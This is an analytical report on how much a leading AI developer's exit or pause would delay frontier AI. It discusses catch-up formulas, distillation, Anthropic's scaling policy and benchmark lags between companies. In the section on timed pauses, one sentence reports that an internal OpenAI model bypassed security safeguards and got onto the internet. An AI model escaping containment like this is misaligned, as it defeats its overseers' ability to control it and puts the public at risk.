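# How much one leading developer's withdrawal would delay frontier AI

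## The claim that another developer would fill the gap

As of December 2026, three companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). If one of them stopped work on stronger models today, the other two would carry on, as would Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers further behind. Another developer would still reach the level of capability that the departed company would have reached next, and the question is how much later.

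People in the AI industry often say that one leading developer's withdrawal would hardly delay frontier AI at all, and many people conclude that a company does nothing for safety by stopping alone. Anthropic has warned that AI is advancing faster than safety work, but this conclusion is one of its main reasons for continuing to develop AI.

### What goes into a frontier model

The *frontier* is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. A *leading developer* is a company whose best model is at that level or within a few months of it. Reaching the frontier takes chips, data, methods and people. A developer starts with pretraining, running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable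 answers then makes the model useful for real tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post on how far AI now does AI research, divides the staff's work into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results).

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. More compute generally produces a stronger model, but better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level, so a developer short of chips can partly compensate by improving them.

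Another developer can also copy a rival's work through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the rival's model many questions, often through the same paid interface that any customer uses, and trains its own model on the answers. It gains some of the capability without repeating the research, provided that somebody still sells access to the stronger model.

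Measuring who is ahead, and by how much, requires a common scale. A single benchmark soon stops distinguishing between good models because they all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It fits a capability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, and slope, a, for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Enough models have been tested on several benchmarks that the index can compare an old model tested only on easy ones with a new model tested only on hard ones. The units are arbitrary, and converting a gap in points into months also requires an estimate of how fast the frontier's ECI score is rising.

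A cruder measure that is easier to picture is the length of software task a model completes half the time. The nonprofit METR estimates this length, counted as the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and has lately doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer three months behind the leader has a model that manages seven-hour tasks when the leader's manages 12-hour ones. If the leader halts at 12 hours, the delay depends on when another developer reaches 24.

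### The argument, premise by premise

The replacement argument goes like this:

1. The leader's rivals are close behind it.
2. They can obtain whatever the leader had.
3. Its exit does not lower their effort.
4. So the delay to the frontier is negligible.
5. So a developer that stops alone buys no safety.

The easiest part of the claim to defend is that the rivals are close. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is an insider's judgement, but benchmark data can check it. A delay of a few months may still matter. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei called a delay of only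 six weeks "very substantial". He was talking about the effect on a company in a tight race, not the value of six weeks to everyone else. Still, if task length doubles every four months, it would grow by about a quarter in six weeks.

Anthropic's June post offers some support for the idea that rivals could obtain what the leader had. Big new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind current models, arrive years apart. In between, developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and the speed of that work depends mostly on tools and resources, which other rich companies also have. But one of those tools is now the developer's own best model. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then an internal model, let them produce about four times what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks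 the true figure was somewhat lower. If a developer keeps such a model in-house, rivals can't get it by hiring people or buying equipment and would have to build one as good themselves.

The premise about effort has the least support. With no leader to chase, the remaining companies might relax, test for longer, or find it harder to raise money. They might equally spend more, since first place would be open. The rivals' speed may therefore depend on the company that leaves, though people who make the replacement argument usually treat it as fixed.

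Even if all of this held and the delay were zero, it would not follow that stopping has no effect on safety. Stopping could make the world less safe, because the company that takes the lead might take fewer precautions. It could also make the world safer, because it might persuade governments or other developers to act. Neither effect depends on the length of the delay. A long delay doesn't guarantee safety either, because someone has to use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He thinks that with current models, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

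### Anthropic's reasons for not pausing alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that history and identifies a collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for the February 2026 rewrite.

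Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The accompanying announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave other reasons: Anthropic's tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might find the strictest security measures impossible to achieve without help. These difficulties would exist even if no rival could replace Anthropic.

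An appendix to the policy shows that Anthropic thinks a pause by one developer can sometimes be useful. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it commits to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy therefore applies the replacement argument by treating a pause as useful for as long as the lead lasts. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

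The June post applies the same thinking to AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, and that it would change who the front-runner is without starting the wider deliberation that the company wants. According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever quietly continues could inherit the lead. With such a system in place, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Like the policy, this passage is about who would lead after a pause, and it gives no figure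 for how many months the pause would add.

Others make similar claims with less argument. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. US developers and policymakers also fear that slowing alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI took a slightly different position in a June 2026 report, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which said that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with any one lab. This objection is about who has the right to decide, so it would apply even if one lab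 could delay frontier AI for years.

### The case that a leader's exit would matter

The main opposing view is that the leader drives the rest of the field, so its exit would slow every developer as well as change which ones are ahead. Some of the best support for this view comes from Amodei himself. His strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a Race to the Top, is for a careful company to compete for recruits and customers and so push the others to match its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that the strategy works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

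Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, infers that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. If so, the replacement argument's premise about effort is wrong, because part of the rivals' present speed is a response to Anthropic. A three-month gap measured while everyone is racing could then take longer than three months to close once the leader has gone. An admission against a company's own interest is decent evidence that this effect exists, but not of its size, which neither writer estimates.

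Amodei also conceded that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. This weakens the worry about handing the lead to somebody careless, since a developer could give up first place and keep some of its influence. The concession supports slowing down more than leaving altogether, because a company that never builds another frontier model will gradually have less to show other developers.

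Supporters of stopping alone also care about the message it sends. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its next model is too dangerous offers stronger evidence of its beliefs than an essay or open letter could, and rivals may be more willing to change their plans than the claim about filling the gap assumes. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. Critics usually reply that a company can send this message only once, and that it has less influence after it stops developing frontier models.

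The technologist Jeremy Howard made a bolder claim in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He argued that the frontier would, by definition, not advance if the developer with the top model gave everyone else access to it but agreed not to use it for frontier AI research. Howard does not want a slowdown himself; he was arguing about what people who do want one should accept. His proposal would work only until the runner-up caught up, and access to the leader's model would help it do so sooner. The frontier would then advance again unless the new leader followed the same rule. If only one company withdrew, the proposal would therefore delay frontier AI but not halt it permanently.

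### Four kinds of withdrawal

Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different events. A *withdrawal* means that a leading developer stops working on more capable models, but its effect depends heavily on what happens to the developer's products, staff and chips.

| Kind of withdrawal | Existing models | Staff | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed pause | Stay on sale | Stay, with some moving to safety work | Serve customers and safety research |
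| Research stop | Stay on sale | Capability researchers change jobs or leave | Mostly serve customers |
| Shutdown with release | Leave the market | Free to join rivals | Pass to other users, including rivals |
| Shutdown with idle chips | Leave the market | Free to join rivals | Nobody uses them |

The only kind of withdrawal with a current example, though a partial one, is a timed pause. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which the company will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Constantin reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research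 on more capable ones. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and got onto the internet. Unless rivals also slow down, a six-week pause can delay the frontier by about six weeks at most, and by less if another developer reaches the same capabilities during the pause.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described Amodei's announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that only delays release can keep training and using stronger models internally, so the frontier keeps advancing even though customers do not see it. But rivals lose the chance to distil the unreleased model.

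In a research stop, the company permanently ends its work on stronger models but keeps selling the ones it has. Rivals can still distil from those models, which helps them reach the level at which the company stopped but not go much beyond it. The company keeps competing for customers for a while, though its products slowly become outdated. Its capability researchers have little reason to stay.

A shutdown with release comes closest to literal replacement. Rivals lose a competitor and a source of outputs to copy, but they can hire the developer's researchers, take over its customers and rent its chips. With those extra resources they might move faster than before, which would shorten the delay the exit caused.

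If the chips stay idle, the world has less computing power for AI, and rivals gain only the developer's staff and customers. This should cause the longer delay of the two shutdowns, and how much longer depends on how far computing power limits progress. It is also harder to arrange. A developer that rents its chips from cloud companies would have to keep paying for machines it does not use, or the owners would rent them to someone else.

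## Lead, lag, catch-up time and delay

When people say that one AI developer is four months behind another, they usually mean that the leader had an equally good model four months ago. That lag doesn't determine how long the runner-up would need to catch up if the leader stopped, or when any developer would reach a level that no model has reached yet. Delay depends on that last date. These quantities can differ a lot, even in a simple example.

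### Four quantities on one timeline

Suppose the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the period since April 2024. A leader reaches 160 points on September 1, 2026 and 165 on January 1, 2027, then withdraws the same day. Its closest rival has just reached 160 points. The rival had been matching the leader's speed of 1.25 points a month but slows to 1 point a month after the leader withdraws, perhaps because it has less to copy or less reason to hurry.

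| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | Leader reaches 160 |
| January 1, 2027 | Leader reaches 165 and halts; rival reaches 160 |
| June 1, 2027 | Rival reaches 165 |
| January 1, 2028 | Leader would have reached 180 |
| September 1, 2028 | Rival reaches 180 |

The *capability gap* is the difference between the two companies' best scores on a given date, here 5 points on the day of the exit. The *calendar lag*, which is also the leader's *lead*, is the time since the leader was at the rival's present level, here four months. The *catch-up time* is how long the rival needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped, here five months because the rival has slowed. The *delay* is how much later someone first reaches a given level without the leader than with it, here eight months for 180 points.

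A delay is always measured for a particular level. In this example, it is zero for 165, which the leader has already reached, and five months for a level just above 165. It grows with each higher level because the rival advances more slowly than the leader would have.

Of the four, the lag and the gap are the easiest to measure, since both need only past scores. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best models of any kind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the strongest open-weight model and found the latest earlier date on which the best model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the old leader's, the average rose to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, or 6.4 months of progress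 at 15 points a year. The measured lag therefore depends on the statistical rule, and quoting it to the nearest week is probably too precise.

Catch-up time is harder to estimate than the lag, because it depends on what the rival does after the leader halts. The two are equal only if the rival covers the remaining ground as fast as the leader did. Delay is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe when a company that left would have reached its next level.

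### The working formula

A formula relates the delay to the lag. Let L be the rival's calendar lag in months when the leader exits, and let H be the number of further months the leader would have needed to reach the target. Progress is counted in leader-months, where one leader-month is the progress the leader makes, or would have made, in one month.

1. At the exit, the rival is L leader-months below the leader and the target is H leader-months above it, so the rival has L + H to cover.
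2. Until then, the rival covered one leader-month each month. If its pace falls by a fraction s, it now covers 1 − s.
3. It therefore reaches the target (L + H)/(1 − s) months after the exit.
4. The leader would have needed H months, and subtracting H leaves the delay:

delay = (L + H)/(1 − s) − H = (L + sH)/(1 − s)

For example, a rival might be two months behind a leader that would have reached the target in 24 months. If the rival keeps its old pace, s is zero and the delay equals the two-month lag. If its pace falls by 10%, which outsiders might struggle to notice, the delay more than doubles to (2 + 2.4)/0.9, or 4.9 months.

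The delays below are in months, for the same 24-month target.

| Pace of the remaining developers | Runner-up 2 months behind | Runner-up 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster (s = −0.1) | −0.4 | 3.3 |
| Unchanged (s = 0) | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% slower (s = 0.1) | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| 20% slower (s = 0.2) | 8.5 | 13.5 |

The formula's first term, L/(1 − s), is the one-off wait for the runner-up to reach the level at which the leader stopped, and it is the same for every later target. The second term, sH/(1 − s), comes from the *pace change*, the lasting rise or fall in the remaining developers' speed, and it grows with the distance to the target. With L = 2 and s = 0.1, the delay is 2.9 months for a target six months away and 8.9 months for one five years away. Someone who says a rival is only two months behind has therefore given a value for L and assumed that s is zero. For a target 24 months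 away, the pace change matters more than the lag once s exceeds L/H, which here is about 8%.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the same distinction for human history as a whole. He uses "delay" for a shift of the entire future path to a later date and "slow-down" for a stretching of the path, so that each stage takes longer. He adds that if a speed-up was bound to happen anyway, whoever causes it has only brought it forward. Similarly, if a leading company exits and another developer soon takes over its role in driving the field, the pace recovers and the temporary slowdown only makes the wait somewhat longer. When the pace falls by s for M months and then recovers before the rival reaches the target, the delay is L + sM. A 10% fall that lasts a year then gives a delay of 3.2 months instead of 4.9.

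A negative s means that the remaining developers speed up, either because they have taken over the leader's staff, chips and customers or because they face fewer competitors. In economist Li Gan's model of racing labs, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the share of computing power that each lab gives to research can fall as labs join, which suggests that it could rise when one leaves. The delay disappears when s equals −L/H. If the target is 24 months away, a rival two months behind cancels the delay with a speed-up of a little over 8%, and a rival six months behind needs 25%. Any larger speed-up brings the target forward. Because a speed-up takes time to make up the lag, the exit almost certainly delays targets only a month or two beyond the halted level.

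The formula does not require steady progress. If the frontier accelerates, later leader-months contain more progress than earlier ones, but the formula still holds as long as s describes how much longer the rival takes to cover each stretch. The formula assumes that the rival was keeping pace with the leader before the exit and that the leader would have stayed ahead until the target was reached.

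### When nobody knows who would have been first

The assumption that the leader would have stayed in front is strong for a target two years away. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on the ECI changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. If another developer would have reached the target first anyway, losing today's leader would not in itself delay reaching that level, though it may still change the others' pace.

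A simple probability model shows how much this matters. Suppose three equally good companies are working towards the same level of capability. Their arrival dates are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and a standard deviation of four months. The frontier reaches that level when the first company does.

*A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* gives the average of the largest of three such numbers as the mean plus 3/(2√π), or 0.85, standard deviations. By symmetry, the earliest of three arrivals comes on average 0.85 standard deviations, or 3.4 months, before the mean. With only two companies, this average lead is 0.56 standard deviations, or 2.3 months. Removing one company, chosen in advance, therefore delays the first arrival by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, or about 1.1 months.

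If someone could predict which company would arrive first and remove it, the frontier would be reached only when the second company arrived, which on average happens at the mean arrival time. The average delay would then be the full 0.85 standard deviations, or 3.4 months.

The second answer is three times the first because a company chosen in advance has only a one-in-three chance of being the one that would have arrived first. Removing the company that would have arrived first causes an average delay of 3.4 months, while removing any other causes none. The overall average of 1.1 months therefore describes any single outcome poorly, since there is usually no delay and occasionally one of several months.

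A forecast of the delay if Anthropic or OpenAI left today concerns a company named in advance. People studying historical breakthroughs tend to start with whoever succeeded first and ask when the next person would have. The gap between first and second is a fair measure of how much sooner the discovery came because of its discoverer, but it overstates the delay anyone should have expected beforehand from removing one of several equal competitors, since that competitor might not have come first. The gap is an appropriate estimate for a company that promises to stop only if it finds itself ahead, as Anthropic does in the appendix to its scaling policy, because the promise takes effect only when stopping would cause a delay.

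These numbers assume that the companies are equal. Suppose instead that one company is expected to arrive four months before each of two others, with the same spread for all three. It would then come first about 63% of the time, and the version of the formula for unequal averages gives a delay of about 3.1 months if it is removed. That delay is shorter than the four months the working formula would give with s at zero, because the leading company may arrive late and either of the others may arrive early.

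The delays also depend on how independent the companies' arrival dates are. A chip shortage could slow every company, and a published discovery could help them all. Such shared luck moves all the arrival dates together without changing the gaps between them. If it accounts for half the variance, the delays fall from 1.1 and 3.4 months to about 0.8 and 2.4. More competitors also reduce the first figure. With four equal companies and the original spread, removing one named in advance delays arrival by 0.7 months. The model leaves out any effect of the exit on the others' speed, so it describes only the one-off wait.

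### A follower that copies the leader

The working formula treats s as a single number that stays fixed after the exit. A rival that relies on copying should behave differently, because it has a lot to copy on the day the leader halts and nothing left to copy once it has drawn level. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model of this process. It has two countries, and the follower's capability rises each month by

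a + δG

where a is progress from the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month through diffusion, the passage of methods and know-how from the leader.

Gan first solves the case in which a and δ are constant. When the leader halts, the gap starts to shrink by a + δG a month. Own research takes off a fixed amount, while diffusion takes off a fixed share of whatever remains, so its contribution fades. The gap reaches zero after a catch-up time of

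T = ln(1 + u)/δ, with u = δG₀/a

where ln is the natural logarithm, G₀ is the gap at the halt and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing one by the other shows how much longer the catch-up takes than the lag:

T/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

This ratio approaches 1 as diffusion becomes negligible, and it rises without limit as the follower depends more on copying.

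If a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. At the halt, the follower gains roughly 0.8 leader-months a month through diffusion and 0.2 through its own research, so diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress. The gap falls from 6 leader-months to 3.5 after three months and 1.9 after six. Closing the remaining 1.9 takes another six months because the follower is by then learning little from the leader and has to rely mostly on its own research.

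In the working formula, s is zero at the halt and rises to about 0.8 by the time the follower catches up. To reach a level six leader-months beyond the halt, a follower moving at a fifth of the leader's old pace would then need about another 30 months, for a total delay of roughly three years. Gan's full version offsets some of this slowdown, because computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Even so, once the follower has caught up, its own research runs at only 0.13 of the pace the leader would have managed at the same date and capability.

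If most of a rival's speed comes from copying the leader, a short lag is weak evidence of how fast the rival would move alone. Copying explains how a rival stays close while the leader is advancing, but people often cite it as a reason why rivals could replace the leader quickly.

In the model, slowing down also has a different effect from stopping. If the leader keeps advancing at a speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, so the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example above, a leader that dropped to half speed would halve the pace of the frontier but stay ahead, with its lead settling at about 2.2 leader-months. A follower that did all its own research at the leader's old pace would overtake the same half-speed leader after 12 months.

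### Where the twelve months comes from

Gan fitted the model to a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, so the catch-up time is an input rather than a finding. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group estimates that the raw US lead over China is about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the US.

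Benchmark data give some support to the first number. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed US capabilities by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. No comparable data exist for the second number, because the US has never halted AI development. From the two estimates, the model derives what else would have to be true if both were right, most importantly that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

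The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is sensitive to the inputs. If the catch-up time is 12 months and speeds are constant, a four-month lag implies a share of 94%, while an eight-month lag implies 58%. The follower's own research would then run at 6% of the leader's old pace with the four-month lag and 42% with the eight-month lag. Both lags are within the AI Futures Project's range.

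Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, partly test the idea that catch-up is faster when the gap is wide. Using data that include LM Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers, they found that developers improve more in the categories where they trail their competitors. This fits Gan's equation, but it would also happen if developers put more effort into their weak points. Raman and colleagues' theory relies on diminishing returns, meaning that gains come more easily at lower levels of performance. A follower would keep that advantage even if the leader withdrew, so the finding can't show how much a rival would slow down.

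### A follower that needs no diffusion

Gan also tested what happens when the follower does more of its own research. The test keeps the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed the same, but lowers diffusion and raises the follower's own research to make up the difference.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|
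| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None, with equal computing power | 1.00 | 4.4 |

Without diffusion, the catch-up time is six months shorter and equals the lag. This requires the follower to have 0.71 of the leader's research capacity, which is what the leader had six months earlier. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

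When Gan halved the diffusion rate and left the follower's own research unchanged, the catch-up time rose from 12 months to 14.9. The test in which Gan blocked diffusion also replaced the lost diffusion with extra research, so it doesn't show that blocking diffusion helps a follower.

The catch-up time depends on chips as well as the gap. If both countries paused for two years and kept installing chips, the gap would not change. But the original follower, which gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, could then close it in 5.7 months instead of 12.

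All of this concerns countries, in a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the leader that halts is the whole US frontier. If only Anthropic withdrew, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models, and one of those two companies would most likely take first place. Neither looks much like Gan's original follower, whose own research amounts to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power.

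The row with equal computing power is probably a better guide to a close American rival. For a follower without diffusion, Gan gives the catch-up time as

T = ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/κ]/γ

where κ is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's and γ is the monthly growth rate of that capacity, set so that it doubles every year. With equal capacity and a lag of two months, T is 1.8 months. For a rival that does its own research, the calendar lag is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the one-off wait. For a rival that mostly copied the company that left, it is too low.

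## How far apart the developers are

Several groups now publish estimates, based on public test scores, of how many months developers are behind the leader. Since 2025, the runner-up has typically been about two months behind. On most overall measures from 2026, the best models that anyone can download are three to six months behind, and they are further behind on tests with private questions. The figures for Chinese models are similar, because most of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

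### From index points to months

Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index can be converted into months using a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before answering) that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month, slightly less than the 15 points a year used earlier, which Epoch AI had measured from April 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the index. The method assumes nothing about how capability changes over time, so the steady rise comes from the data.

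Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, shows how the conversion works. It scored 157.3, while the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. Dividing the 5.2-point gap by 1.17 points per month gives a lag of 4.4 months. The first model to score at least 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, which also gives a lag of 4.4 months. Measured against the trend line, which crossed 157.3 in early February, the lag is 5.1 months. This figure is higher because Fable 5 was about a point below the line by July.

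The number of months a gap represents also depends on the period. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so a five-point gap represented ten months. The same gap now represents about four months, or two if progress has recently doubled in speed.

### The leading companies

GPT-4 had the longest lead on record. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no model scored higher until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 352 days later. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), at a little over three months from December 2024.

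The Decoder reported that the median model has stayed in first place for seven weeks since GPT-4 lost the lead. Companies tend to lead for longer, because the model that takes over often comes from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of record-holders, only nine of the 17 changes put a different company in front. The median company stay was 11 weeks. OpenAI had three spells of six to seven months each, while Google's two lasted 16 and 23 days.

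How long a model stays in first place is also a poor guide to how far ahead of second place it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after 69 days, but o1 stayed first for another five weeks. The working formula uses the size of the lead, which can be calculated for the start of each quarter from Epoch AI's scores, using a rate of 14 points a year.

| Date | Leader | Runner-up | Gap in points | Gap in months |
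|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| April 2025 | Google | OpenAI | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Google | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | (tied) | 0 | 0 |

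The median is 1.7 months and the average is 2.2. The last row uses rounded scores from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 169.

The gap opened again on November 9, when Claude Fable 5.2 was released with a score of 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the trend pace, this is a lead of 4.3 months. But Anthropic had only reached 169 in September, so OpenAI was at most about two months behind in calendar time. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by November 26, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and that it and Fable 5.2 were the top two models on the index.

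A lead of one point could easily be noise, but a lead of three probably isn't. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which was three points lower in October.

Epoch AI's September dataset is the latest to cover the whole field on one scale. It gives these positions for August 13, 2026, when Anthropic led with 162.5.

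| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind, from points | Months since another company reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
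| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 | 19.8 |

Small score differences can change the last column a lot because the frontier moves in steps. Meta's model beat GPT-5.2 Pro by less than a tenth of a point. If it had scored a tenth of a point lower, Meta would have been eight months behind instead of six.

A developer's position can also change overnight. The day before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its best model was 8.4 points below o1, a gap of seven months at today's pace. A day later, its best model was less than one point below. Google was level with Moonshot in August 2026, and by mid-October Gemini 4 Argon had brought it within three points of first place. For the leading companies, the lag on a single date mostly reflects who released a model last, so an average over a year or two is a better value for the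 formula.

### Open-weight models

Epoch AI has made two general estimates of how far open-weight models lag, and the second is slightly larger. In October 2025, it found an average lag of three months, or about seven points. Its figure for the first five months of 2026 was four months and eight points.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight release, it counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model had first scored at least as well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current open-weight leader, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American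 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 64-day gap is counted to the day K3.1 Pro could be downloaded, but Moonshot had started selling access to it on October 23, when it was only 52 days behind. The 52-day gap is more relevant to how quickly Moonshot could replace a leader.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. They chose separate benchmarks for each era and averaged the scores. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, open models needed 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

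Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the finding is compatible with the slightly growing lag that Epoch AI found. Cloutier and colleagues timed how long followers took to reach a fixed target, while Epoch AI measured how far they were behind a moving frontier. Followers can reach each old target sooner without getting any closer to the newest model.

The estimated gap is also larger when the test questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or close imitations of them, so public tests probably understate the gap. But private tests could overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and some of these providers run the models badly.

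Specialised tests also point to longer lags. In September 2026, open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. They also described a trial on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, in which open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that closed models did best.

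### Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. This is the longest recent official estimate. CAISI's method resembles the ECI, but on its scale 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

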